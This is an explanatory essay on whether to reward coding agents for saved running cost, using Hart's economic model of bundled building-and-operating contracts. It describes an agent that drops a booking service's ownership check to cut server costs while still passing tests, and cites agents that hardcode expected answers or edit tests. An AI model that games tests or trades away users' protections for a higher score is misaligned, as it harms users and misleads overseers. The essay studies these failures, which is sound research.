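# One combined reward or separate rewards when cost-saving shortcuts cause unmeasured harm

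## What is the choice between one combined reward and separate rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the system's work leads to later costs, such as the cost of running a program on servers, the designer can include those costs in the score or leave them out. A combined reward scores the system on both how well it does its own task and the later costs that its work causes or saves. Under separate rewards, each stage of the work earns reward only for its own measured result. The choice matters because some ways of saving money hurt people without lowering any score.

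A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code with little supervision. Suppose one is asked to write an online booking service for a chain of guest houses. The service has to run every day on servers that cost money, and the agent can lower that cost by designing the service well. For example, it might keep a small table of free rooms instead of searching every booking ever made whenever a visitor picks a date, which would make pages load faster and reduce the server bill.

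The agent can also lower the bill by dropping checks that protect users. For example, a booking service should check that the person asking to see a booking is the person who made it, which adds one database query per page. Without this check, anyone who changes the number at the end of the web address can read a stranger's name, phone number and travel dates. The service's tests make, change and cancel a booking, but they don't try to open somebody else's, so a service without the check passes them all.

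The good design is a productive investment because it lowers later cost and raises the benefit to people. Dropping the check is a harmful shortcut because it lowers cost but reduces the benefit to people by more than it saves. This loss of benefit is unmeasured harm, meaning that no score used in training includes it.

### What a reward is, and why it leaves things out

A reward is a number that a program or a person assigns to an attempt. For coding agents, the number usually comes from automated tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical arrangement from the training of the team's own models, in which a script runs tests on the finished code and the pass or fail result is the reward.

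Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, who trained a coding agent to write safer programs, set out how such a number changes behaviour. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The training program then works out how far each attempt stands above or below the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

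Here $\operatorname{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. Over many rounds, the model produces more of whatever scored well. Two attempts in the group with the same reward get the same $\hat{A}_i$, regardless of how they would affect the guests.

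A reward can depend only on what someone has recorded and turned into a number, and that record is never complete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward to an employment contract that cannot cover every circumstance. Designers overlook some cases, find some too expensive to write down, and have no workable way to score others. They conclude that gaps in a reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) draw the same parallel for current language-model agents.

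### How visible the harm is

"Unmeasured" covers several different situations, and the missing ownership check could fall into any of them.

Perhaps nobody ever notices. A stranger reads a few hundred bookings and leaves no trace that anyone looks at. That harm is unobserved.

Suppose a guest comes across another guest's details and writes to the front desk. Somebody has now observed the harm, but it still isn't scoreable, meaning recorded reliably enough to use in a reward. The email doesn't give a particular training attempt a score, and most exposures produce no email. Economists make the same distinction between what people can observe and what a court could verify, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out. Some observed outcomes can be made scoreable. The Qwen Team extracted training signals from users' written feedback and behaviour, and reported a gain of 13.3 percentage points on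 one of their private benchmarks.

Harm can also appear after the training program has scored the attempt. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a second programming task on top of two versions of a first task, one written by a human and one by an agent. When the second task failed on the agent's version but succeeded on the human's, the clearest predictors were subtle differences in how the two versions handled bad input and errors. A score given at the end of the first task would not have included these later failures.

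Finally, someone can write a test for the harm so that it can be scored. *BaxBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks for the server side of web applications, runs both functional tests and attacks against the finished program. If an attack logged in as one guest and requested another guest's booking, the missing check would be recorded as a failure.

### The dilemma

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the booking service, and all four pass the tests. The numbers in this example are invented. Money is in dollars a month, and the effect on users is measured by what they would pay to gain or avoid it.

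| Version of the service | Running cost saved | Unrecorded effect on users | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good design | 300 | +200 | +500 |
| Check dropped | 200 | −900 | −700 |
| Good design and check dropped | 500 | −700 | −200 |

If the reward contains only the test result, all four attempts receive the same reward. The agent then has nothing to learn from and is pushed towards neither the shortcut nor the good design. Wang and colleagues discard groups with equal rewards from training.

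If the reward also gives full credit for saved running cost, the values of $\hat{A}_i$ from top to bottom are about −1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and 1.39. Training now most strongly favours the last row, where the design improves and the check disappears. Giving less reward for each dollar saved would not separate the saving due to the better design from the saving due to the missing check, since both enter the reward through the same server bill.

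The better choice of reward depends on the size of the harm. With the numbers above, the combined reward produces a service that leaves everyone, taken together, worse off than the plain one does (−200 against 0). If the exposed bookings had cost users 300 instead of 900, dropping the check would still be a harmful shortcut, but the last row would come to +400, and the combined reward would do better than a reward that leaves out running cost. The economist Oliver Hart's 2003 model of public facilities has the same structure. It deals with when to hire one contractor both to build and to run a facility, and when to hire two.

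Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from economics two pieces of advice that conflict here. The first is to reward wider consequences of the agent's work as well as the task itself. A system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue and lose it for bad publicity, since these carry information about values that nobody wrote into the tagging task. The second is to weaken the reward for something easy to measure when it would crowd out something harder to measure. A self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could easily give it, because considerate driving is much harder to reward and the car would otherwise neglect it. Both pieces of advice apply to the booking service's saved running cost, which is a wider consequence of the agent's work but is also easy to measure, so rewarding it crowds out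 what is harder to measure.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the specified reward but fails at what the designer wanted. The familiar cases involve manipulating the evaluation. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives the example of agents that write the expected answers into the code or edit the tests. The booking agent, by contrast, passes its tests without cheating, and its savings are real.

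Formal definitions of reward hacking still cover this case, but they differ on what counts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if raising the expected score can never lower the expected true value. By that standard the combined reward is hackable at either level of harm, because moving from the good design alone to the good design without the check raises the reward and lowers the total effect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if it is worse than that of a base policy, the behaviour from which one starts. If the plain service is the starting point, the outcome at −200 qualifies and the outcome at +400 does not, even though both involve removing a protection.

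Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all possible randomised ways of behaving, two reward functions can be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant. The tests-only reward is constant across the four rows of the table, which makes it safe there but also means that nothing can be learned from it.

### What "separate" can mean

People who say that they keep rewards separate may be describing any of four arrangements, and only some of them affect the shortcut.

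Rewards are separate in the strict sense when each stage earns reward only for its own measured result. The agent that writes the booking service is rewarded based on the tests, and whoever or whatever runs the service is rewarded based on the server bill. If the way the code is written lowers that bill, the agent that wrote it earns no reward for the saving.

A weaker practice is to log the scores separately and then add them up, which trains the agent exactly as one combined reward would. If a passed test suite counts as 100 points and each dollar saved as one, the last row of the table earns 100 for tests and 500 for cost, and the training program uses $r_i = 600$. A single reward that returned the same totals would produce the same $\hat{A}_i$ values and the same update to the model. Rescaling each score before the addition changes the outcome only because it changes how much each score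 counts in the sum. Separate columns may help a person reading the logs notice that cost is falling suspiciously fast, but they don't change what the agent learns unless that person steps in.

A designer can also combine the scores by a rule other than addition. Wang and colleagues ran functional tests and security tests on each piece of code. Code that passed both received 1, code that worked but was insecure received 0.5, and code that applied cleanly but failed the functional tests received −0.5 regardless of security. Security therefore added half a point when the code worked and nothing when it didn't, which no weighted sum of the two results could reproduce. Rules of this kind can prevent a gain on one score from offsetting a loss on another, if both can be scored.

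The last arrangement keeps a score out of training and uses it only for checking. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) reports separate functional and security results for server programs and hides both sets of tests from the agent. SpecBench, a benchmark described in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, compares pass rates on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks and treats the difference as a measure of reward hacking. A score kept out of training does not influence the agent, so it remains usable as evidence of the other scores' effects, but it does not by itself improve the agent's behaviour.

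### Neglect and trading away

An unmeasured quality can suffer because nothing in the reward supports it, or because sacrificing it raises the reward. You can tell which by checking how the score changes when the quality gets slightly worse. The score stays the same if the quality is only being neglected, but rises if training is actively sacrificing it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and ignores a vase in its path. This is neglect, because breaking the vase doesn't change the robot's reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model neglect as a division of limited effort. The agent allocates some of its effort according to the designer's true priorities and the rest according to the evaluation, so qualities outside the evaluation get less effort than they should.

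Agents can write a lot of unsafe code just by neglecting security. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 feature requests from real software projects, each for a feature that human programmers had once written insecurely. The agent with the best functional results, built on the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. Models have improved since, but on these tasks Wang and colleagues still found a wider gap between working and secure solutions for the much stronger GPT 5.6 Sol than for the small model they had trained on security.

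One failure that Zhao and colleagues examined closely resembles the booking shortcut. In a login feature for Django, a widely used web framework, the secure version runs a dummy password check when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version returned at once, which takes less work but lets an attacker use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. Nothing in the benchmark rewarded the faster reply, so the case is better read as neglect, although this leaves open what the model's original training rewarded.

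If the robot with the boxes is also rewarded for speed, walking round the vase lowers its score, so training pushes it to go straight through. A limited resource can have the same effect even when the reward doesn't explicitly penalize using it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when qualities compete for a shared resource and the reward includes only some of them, a system that settles at the optimum of that reward drives the others to their minimum. In their illustration, a recommendation system affects four qualities whose squares may add up to at most 100. If it were rewarded for all four, it would bring each to 5, for a total of 20. When only two are rewarded, it raises those to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14.1.

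The booking shortcut is a case of trading away. The ownership check costs money on every page view, so under a combined reward each attempt that leaves it out scores higher than the same attempt with it. Training therefore discourages the check for as long as any attempts include it, whether the agent omits it by deleting it or by never writing it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts security failures in agents' code by whether the agent left out a defence, built an inadequate one or introduced a new flaw. These categories are useful for finding failures but don't show whether a reward encouraged them.

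If saved running cost is removed from the agent's reward, the agent no longer gains by skipping ownership checks, but it may still omit them through neglect. An agent that already tends to write these checks has no reason to stop, while one that tends to forget them, like most of those Zhao and colleagues tested, will keep forgetting them.

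## When does an economic model favour bundling the tasks, and when separating them?

Oliver Hart's model of bundled contracts grew out of earlier work on prisons. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should hire a private company. They assumed that any contract for the service has gaps. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons in the United States, had 463 standards for adult prisons, including standards for the calories in meals and the hours of staff training. Few concerned how capable guards must be, so a company could hire cheaper guards without breaking a contract based on those standards.

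In the 1997 model, a prison manager can put effort into two kinds of innovation that the contract doesn't cover. Effort $i$ produces quality improvements worth $\beta(i)$ to the public after subtracting their cost. Effort $e$ saves $c(e)$ in running costs but lowers quality by $b(e)$. All these amounts are in dollars.

A private operator can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, since a loss of quality outside the contract doesn't reduce his fee. He therefore keeps cutting until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar, or $c'(e)=1$, where the prime marks the effect of one more dollar of effort. Society would want him to stop earlier, when the saving minus the harm to quality equals one dollar, or $c'(e)-b'(e)=1$. To profit from a quality improvement, however, he needs the government to agree to pay for it. The model assumes that the two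 sides split the gain equally, so he stops when his half of the gain from the last dollar equals one dollar, or $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i)=1$, and improves quality less than he should.

A public employee needs the government's permission to cut costs or improve quality. The government counts the harm to quality when it bargains over a cost cut, so the employee has no reason to look for savings that aren't worth the harm. But he gets at most half the net gain from his ideas, and less if the government can replace him and keep using them, so he puts too little effort into both. In this model, private operation always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse.

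The better arrangement depends mainly on how much damage the cost cutting does. Careless rubbish collection does little harm, so Hart and colleagues favoured private companies for that work. Public employees do better if the damage nearly cancels the saving and there is little quality innovation to lose. Hart and colleagues thought that prisons came close to meeting these conditions, especially maximum-security prisons, where poorly trained guards may use force without good reason. They had no systematic evidence on quality in private prisons, so they relied on judgement when applying the model to them.

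For simplicity, they also assumed that cost cutting never does more damage than it saves. That leaves out harmful shortcuts such as the booking service's missing ownership check. Hart's later model includes them.

### Hart's model of building and running

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, leaves out public employees and asks whether the government should hire one private company to both build and run a prison or a separate company for each task. Economists call the single contract bundling, and it corresponds to the combined reward in training.

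The builder can make two investments that the contract neither requires nor forbids. Investment $i$ makes the building better and easier to run. Hart suggests a more pleasant, airier prison. Investment $e$ lowers running costs at the expense of quality. Here his example is an electric fence, which makes escapes less likely and so allows the operator to employ fewer guards, but may not be what the government had in mind. The benefit of the prison to society, $B$, and the cost of running it, $C$, are

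$$B = B_0 + \beta(i) - b(e)$$

$$C = C_0 - \gamma(i) - c(e)$$

The basic prison has benefit $B_0$ and running cost $C_0$. The productive investment adds $\beta(i)$ to the benefit and takes $\gamma(i)$ off the running cost. The shortcut takes $c(e)$ off the running cost and $b(e)$ off the benefit. Gains and savings grow more slowly as spending rises, while harm grows faster. In the 1997 model, a quality improvement typically raised costs. Here $i$ lowers them, which gives the government a reason to let the builder profit from low running costs.

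Start with what would be best for everyone together. The net benefit is $B-C-i-e$, so society should spend on $i$ until one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar in benefit and savings combined:

$$\beta'(i^*) + \gamma'(i^*) = 1$$

For the shortcut, Hart assumes that $c'(0)-b'(0)<1$. The first dollar spent on it returns less than a dollar after subtracting the harm, and each later dollar returns even less, so the best amount to spend is $e^*=0$. This condition is slightly broader than the definition of a harmful shortcut because it also includes actions that save a little more than the harm they do, but not enough to repay the builder's spending on them.

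**Separate contracts.** The government pays the builder a fixed price $P_0$ and later auctions the contract to run the prison. Competition among operators brings their price down to the running cost $C$. The builder chooses $i$ and $e$ to maximise

$$P_0 - i - e$$

and therefore sets both to zero. He puts up the cheapest prison that satisfies the contract. Any saving in running costs would lower the price that the government pays the operator, which is of no use to the builder. He spends too little on the productive investment but, having no interest in running costs, exactly the right amount on the shortcut.

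**Bundling.** The government now pays one company a fixed price $P$ for the building and its operation. The company maximises

$$P - C - i - e = P - C_0 + \gamma(i) + c(e) - i - e$$

which gives $\gamma'(i)=1$ and $c'(e)=1$. It makes no difference if the company hires a subcontractor to run the prison, because competition makes the subcontractor's price equal to $C$ as well. The company counts the whole effect of its choices on running cost and ignores their effect on the benefit. It therefore makes more of the productive investment than the separate builder would, though still less than $i^*$. It also takes the shortcut, which the separate builder would not.

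Competition among builders means that the government ends up paying exactly what the work costs in both cases, so its own payoff is the same as the net benefit to society. Subtracting one case from the other shows what bundling gains:

$$\underbrace{\beta(i)+\gamma(i)-i}_{\text{gain from better building}} \; - \; \underbrace{\left[\,b(e)+e-c(e)\,\right]}_{\text{loss from the shortcut}}$$

with $i$ and $e$ at the levels that the bundled company chooses. The government should bundle if the gain is larger than the loss.

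Hart concludes that the choice depends on what a contract can specify. Separate contracts are better when the government can describe a good building in detail but can't describe good service. The contract then already secures most of what the productive investment $i$ would add, so bundling gains little, and the company would have plenty of room for shortcuts on service. Bundling is better when the building is hard to specify but the government has good measures of the service and can penalise a company that lets quality fall. The productive investment then matters more, and there is little room for shortcuts.

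Hart speculates that separate contracts suit prisons and schools, while bundling suits hospitals, because a hospital building is very complex and specifying it may be harder than measuring how patients are treated. He also warns against the common argument that bundling lets the government stop specifying the building and just pay for the service. This saves on writing contracts, but it may let the company build worse than the old specification allowed, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of the better incentive that bundling gives.

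### A worked case

Hart gives no numbers, so the following functions are invented:

$$\beta(i)=2\sqrt{i}, \qquad \gamma(i)=4\sqrt{i}, \qquad c(e)=3e-\tfrac{1}{2}e^2, \qquad b(e)=ke$$

$k$ is the harm done by each dollar the builder spends on the shortcut. In Hart's model, harm grows at an increasing rate as $e$ rises, but a constant $k$ keeps the arithmetic simple. The first dollar spent on the shortcut saves three dollars, so Hart's condition holds whenever $k$ is above 2. When $k$ is 3 or more, the shortcut always does more harm than it saves.

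At the social optimum, $1/\sqrt{i}+2/\sqrt{i}=1$, so $i=9$ and $e=0$. The investment costs 9 and brings 18 in benefit and savings, a net gain of 9 over the basic prison. Under separate contracts, $i=e=0$ and the gain is zero.

Under bundling, $2/\sqrt{i}=1$ gives $i=4$. That investment brings 12 and costs 4, for a gain of 8. For the shortcut, $3-e=1$ gives $e=2$, which saves 4, costs 2 and does $2k$ of harm. The total is

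$$8+4-2-2k = 10-2k$$

or 4 at $k=3$, zero at $k=5$ and −2 at $k=6$. Between these two arrangements the government should bundle as long as $k$ is below 5.

The company does the same thing at every value of $k$ because the harm never enters its profit. Running costs fall by 12 each time, and a third of that saving comes from the shortcut. At $k=6$, the government would see a large saving but still be worse off than with the basic prison.

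### Paying for part of the saving

Hart compares two extremes. The builder bears none of the running cost or all of it. Suppose instead that he bears a share $w$, the cost weight, and the government pays the rest. He now keeps $w$ dollars of every dollar saved, so he invests until $w\gamma'(i)=1$ and, if the shortcut is worth taking at all, $wc'(e)=1$. With the functions above,

$$i = 4w^2, \qquad e = \max\left(0,\; 3-\frac{1}{w}\right)$$

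| Cost weight $w$ | Productive investment $i$ | Shortcut $e$ | Net gain at $k=3$ | Net gain at $k=5$ | Net gain at $k=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate contracts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (bundling) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The first dollar spent on the shortcut saves three dollars. At a weight of one third, the builder keeps one of them, so he only breaks even and has no reason to take the shortcut. The first dollars spent on better building save far more than three, so he still invests some money in that. At $k=6$ this is the best weight available, and it does better than both of Hart's arrangements. At $k=5$, where those two tie at zero, it still yields 3.56.

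Full weight remains best at $k=3$, where the extra productive investment outweighs the damage. As $k rises, the best weight stays at 1 until $k$ reaches about 3.22, then jumps down to one third. The weights in between are not best at that point because they trigger the shortcut without adding enough productive investment to offset its harm. Even at $k=3$, a designer who raised the weight from a third to a half would get a slightly worse result and might wrongly conclude that full weight would be worse still.

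In Hart's model, the first dollar spent on the shortcut always saves a finite amount, $c'(0)$, so any weight up to $1/c'(0)$ eliminates the shortcut. But a weight this low is useful only if it leaves some productive investment, which requires $\gamma'(0)>c'(0)$, meaning that the easiest improvement to the building must save more per dollar than the easiest shortcut. If the shortcut saves more, lowering the weight eliminates the productive investment first.

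The shortcut must also have some downside for the builder, or lowering the weight won't discourage it. Dropping the booking service's ownership check had no downside for the builder, so any positive weight would still leave a reason to do it. Penalizing the builder for part of the harm would instead make the shortcut itself less rewarding.

Sharing the running cost is also difficult in practice, since it requires the government to know what that cost is. Under full bundling nobody has to verify the cost, because the company pays it. Hart considers tying the builder's pay to the price of the later operating contract, but objects that a court may not be able to verify that price. Hart and colleagues had already ruled out cost sharing in their 1997 model by assuming that costs can't be verified or transferred.

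Dalen and Moen, in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, drop that assumption. They let the government share costs with a private firm, which weakens the firm's reason to sacrifice quality. But a manager who bears only part of the firm's costs also has less reason to avoid waste and may spend money on perks for himself. Suppose a perk costs a dollar and the manager values it at 50 cents. He won't buy it if he bears the full cost, but he will at $w=1/3$, when it costs him only 33 cents. Society loses 50 cents each time, so about seven dollars of such spending would use up the whole gain of 3.56 in the worked case.

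Dalen and Moen assume that a government can watch costs more closely in a firm it owns, so public managers have less opportunity for perks. They conclude that public ownership is still preferable when the sacrifice of quality is an important problem. This result depends on the perks, because if giving costs a low weight in managers' rewards did not encourage perks, the government could protect quality that way without owning the firm.

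### When better building raises running costs

In Hart's model, both investments lower running costs. Other economists have asked what happens when a better building costs more to run. In *Building and Managing Facilities for Public Services*, Bennett and Iossa (2002) find that bundling is always optimal if the building stage has a positive effect on the running stage, and that separate contracts tend to be better if the effect is negative. In the published version (Bennett and Iossa 2006), they also consider who should own the facility when the contract ends, which depends partly on how useful the facility is for other purposes and how uncertain demand for the service is.

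Martimort and Pouyet (2006), in *Build It or Not*, reach a similar result by a different route. In their main model the contract can reward quality, but only through an imperfect measurement. Write $x$ for the builder's effort and $y$ for the operator's. Measured quality is $x$ plus random noise, and the running cost is

$$C = \eta - y - \delta x$$

where $\eta$ is also random. If $\delta$ is positive, better building makes the facility cheaper to run. If it is negative, better building makes it more expensive. Companies dislike risk, so the government has to compensate them whenever their pay depends on luck.

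Under separate contracts, only a bonus on measured quality motivates the builder. To get effort $x$, the government must set the bonus at $x$ per unit, and a large bonus exposes the builder to a lot of risk from measurement noise. A bundled company also benefits from lower running costs, so it already has a reason to build well if $\delta$ is positive. The government can then get the same effort from a bonus of only $x-\delta y$. It pays less compensation for risk and can ask for more effort at both stages.

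By the same formula, a negative $\delta$ weakens the case for bundling. Bundling then gives the company a reason to build worse, because lower quality reduces its running costs, and the government needs a larger bonus just to offset this. In an example with invented values, each unit of quality is worth 2 and both sources of risk have a weight of 1. With $\delta=1$, separate contracts achieve a net value of 2.5 and bundling achieves 3.5, out of a possible 5. With $\delta=-1$, separate contracts achieve 0.5 and bundling 0.3, out of a possible 1.

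The ownership check has a negative $\delta$, since it protects guests but raises the running cost. Hart would call leaving it out a shortcut, while Martimort and Pouyet would call including it quality that costs more to run. In both models, the bundled company has a reason to leave it out. The small table of free rooms has a positive $\delta$. When a project contains both kinds of choice, $\delta$ doesn't have a single sign, so Hart's comparison of gains and losses is still needed.

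In these results, the sign of $\delta$ determines whether to bundle or separate the tasks only for choices that make the facility better. Bundling is not necessarily safe when the builder's choices reduce running costs, because Hart's shortcut reduces them too.

Martimort and Pouyet also consider quality that no contract can reward. They find that if the government owns the facility and better building raises running costs, bundling and separate contracts perform equally well. The separate builder already puts no effort into unrewarded quality, so bundling can't reduce that effort further. The combined reward does harm when there is something to cut, such as a protection that the builder would otherwise have included. Hart's $e$ allows for this because it lowers the benefit below the basic level.

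In another extension, the government hires two companies but makes the builder's pay depend on the operator's costs. The builder then has a reason to lower running costs even though it doesn't run the facility. In AI terms, this is a combined reward, although two parties do the work. Martimort and Pouyet show that this arrangement can outperform bundling when running costs are highly predictable, since the government can then set each company's incentive separately. When costs are unpredictable, both companies bear the same risk and the government has to compensate both for it. Bundling remains better if good building lowers running costs only slightly.

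The gain from bundling may also depend on how much it costs to build well. Bentz, Grout and Halonen (2005), in *What Should Governments Buy from the Private Sector*, assume that only the operator knows whether running costs are high or low, and that it earns more when they are low. A company that both builds and operates therefore wants a building that is cheap to run. If such a building costs little extra, the company will build it without any extra payment from the government. If it costs a lot extra, the government has to raise the service payments to make the investment worthwhile, and past some point it does better to pay the builder and the operator separately.

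Bentz and colleagues point out that governments that choose well will bundle the projects that are cheap anyway. Bundled projects will then look more efficient than the others in comparisons of real projects, even if bundling the others would not have made them cheaper.

### Does the theory help with public services?

In *A critical assessment of the incomplete contracts theory for private participation*, Dagdeviren and Robertson accept that long-term contracts are incomplete, but argue that incomplete contracts theory offers "no guidance on efficient forms of ownership for public services", because hiring a private company merely replaces one incomplete contract with another.

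Their case is Ghana's urban water supply. In 2006 a private operator took over its management under a five-year contract. The contract required the operator to reduce the share of water lost or unpaid for by at least five per cent a year, but didn't state the starting level. The two sides were still arguing about starting levels and penalties in 2010. Fines for poor water quality depended on data the operator itself had to supply, and the contract set no fine for failing to supply it. The state water company never managed to impose a penalty. The operator used less electricity per cubic metre of water, but unit costs rose and the water repeatedly failed quality standards.

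Dagdeviren and Robertson stress that none of these gaps arose because the future was unpredictable. The state could have installed meters and measured the losses before it signed. Some managers told them that the state had left gaps on purpose, to avoid later disputes over the starting levels. Others blamed political pressure to finish quickly, with more than 100 million dollars in World Bank grants at stake. In the 1997 model the government can exploit its employee by replacing him once he has had his ideas, but in Ghana the private company exploited the state, since its fee was guaranteed and it had little to gain from a clearer contract.

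Part of the criticism comes from a misreading. Dagdeviren and Robertson quote Hart and colleagues as calling the case for private provision "extremely strong" for prisons, schools, rubbish collection and weapons. In the 1997 paper, those words apply only to schools that compete for pupils whose parents hold vouchers. Hart and colleagues make a case against private operation of prisons, and they also favour government employees for foreign policy.

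The best reply to the main charge is that the theory was meant to give different answers for different public services, depending on how much harm the cost cutting does, how much there is to gain from innovation and what a contract can specify. Hart and colleagues also anticipated something like the Ghanaian contract when they observed that lazy or unmotivated politicians may write poor contracts and fail to enforce them. They counted this against privatisation because the government is then stuck with the result. The Ghanaian operator had a guaranteed fee and so gained little by cutting running costs. Its rising unit costs therefore don't contradict a theory about companies that keep what they save.

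This reply doesn't answer all of the criticism. Hart takes the gaps in the contract as given, but the Ghanaian state could have closed several of them cheaply. A buyer in that position should improve the contract before choosing between one company and two. The model also adds everyone's gains and losses into a single sum of money, which doesn't show whether a saving came at the expense of the poorest households. Dagdeviren and Robertson calculate that the poorest fifth of Ghanaian households could not afford even the minimum amount of water.

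The choice also depends on the size of a harm that nobody has measured, a difficulty Dagdeviren and Robertson don't raise. In the worked case, the government has to know whether $k$ is above or below 5 to choose between Hart's two arrangements. Hart's rule of thumb about what a contract can specify solves this problem only roughly. A low cost weight solves it better where the conditions for it hold. At $w=1/3$ the net gain is 3.56 whatever the value of $k$, because the builder doesn't take the shortcut. To find that weight, the government needs to know how much money the easiest shortcut would save, which is much easier to estimate than how much harm it would do. If $k$ is only 3, the net gain will be 0.44 lower than it would have been without this caution.

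## Does the economic model apply to a trained AI system?

In Hart's model, the builder's choices depend on what he earns and what his investments cost him. A trained AI system doesn't earn or spend money, so Hart's results apply to it only if something in its training influences its behavior the way earnings and costs influence the builder's.

### Two lessons from contract theory

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want designers to treat a reward the way economists treat an incomplete contract, by asking which incomplete version works best. They draw two conflicting lessons, which come from different results in contract theory.

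One solution comes from work on who should own an asset. The owner keeps the profit and decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect the profit most. If that is the contractor, it may be best to sell him the firm. He pays a lump sum for the project and keeps everything it earns, so he bears the full effect of each decision. This gives the best possible result if he can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk. An AI system can't own anything, but a designer can reward it for the firm's overall results. Facebook's news feed, for example, optimised clicks in ways that may have driven people away in the long run. "Selling the firm" would mean rewarding the algorithm for everything that users, advertisers and the company care about.

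This seems to favour the combined reward, but the owner of a whole firm bears its losses as well as its savings. If guests stopped booking after a data leak, the owner of the guest houses would lose money. Hart's bundled company bears only the running cost. Similarly, an agent rewarded for a lower server bill gains from the savings but doesn't share the guests' losses. Adding lost bookings and complaints to its reward would bring its incentives closer to an owner's, though only for harms that guests find out about.

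*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the other lesson, using the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor finds an hour of either kind of work equally tiring, and he is willing to work a certain number of hours without extra pay. If he gives no attention to the unmeasured work, the job is worth nothing. The paper proves that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one in this case has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

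A fixed wage leaves the contractor indifferent about how to divide his hours, so he is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, an hour spent on speed earns him more than an hour spent on detail, so he puts all his hours into speed.

The result is less extreme when the two kinds of work compete only in part. If measurement is exact, the best bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured work is

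$$\alpha = B_m - B_u\,\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}$$

Here $B_m$ and $B_u$ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the contractor's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work he gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a teacher's drilling for a test is worth 10 a unit, teaching children to think is worth 8 a unit, and each unit of drilling displaces half a unit of teaching them to think. The bonus for test scores should then be $10 - 0.5 \times 8 = 6$. If drilling made it easier to teach thinking, the fraction would be negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

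Selling the firm works if the overall results include the harm. When nobody notices a leak, no measure includes its harm, so the multitask result applies instead.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other worker the rest. For the booking service, that would mean one agent tunes the database and earns reward for savings, while another writes the access checks and earns no reward for savings. The arrangement fails if the first agent can delete the second agent's checks.

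### Hart's terms in the booking service

The table below applies Hart's terms to the booking service. It is not taken from a published source.

| Hart's model | Booking service |
|---|---|
| Government | Designer of the reward |
| Builder | Agent that writes the service |
| Operator | Whoever or whatever runs it |
| Written specification of the building | Functional tests |
| Running cost $C$ | Server bill |
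| Productive investment $i$ | Small table of free rooms |
| Shortcut $e$ | Leaving out the ownership check |
| Harm $b(e)$ | Guests' loss of privacy |
| Separate contracts | Reward for passing tests only |
| Bundling | Reward for passing tests and for saved running cost |

*Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023) lists many questions about AI that economists could work on, but not whether to bundle rewards. Siegmann also doubts the comparison with contracts, saying that it shows how hard it is to specify a goal but "hasn't helped us so far" in solving the problem. Two of the differences Siegmann names matter here: training can change the agent's preferences, and a designer can reward the system only in advance.

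Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, find the comparison more useful. They treat a language model's reward as an incomplete contract and look to social norms, economics and contract law for ways to deal with the gaps. They also describe the model as implicitly accepting or rejecting the contract, and count a failure to converge on the desired output as rejection. This takes the comparison too far, since training can also fail because the reward is too noisy or the model too weak.

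### What takes the place of effort?

Hart's separate builder ignores both investments because each costs him money and brings him nothing. A coding agent has no such cost, and a tests-only reward gives its code the same score with or without the ownership check, so Hart's prediction that the builder will do the bare minimum doesn't follow for the agent. The agent keeps doing what its earlier training taught it, apart from side effects of what it learns on other tasks.

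The designer can give the agent a reason to save effort by penalizing it for the time it takes or for the tokens it uses (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Even a reward based only on tests then encourages the agent to leave out the check, because writing it slightly lowers the reward.

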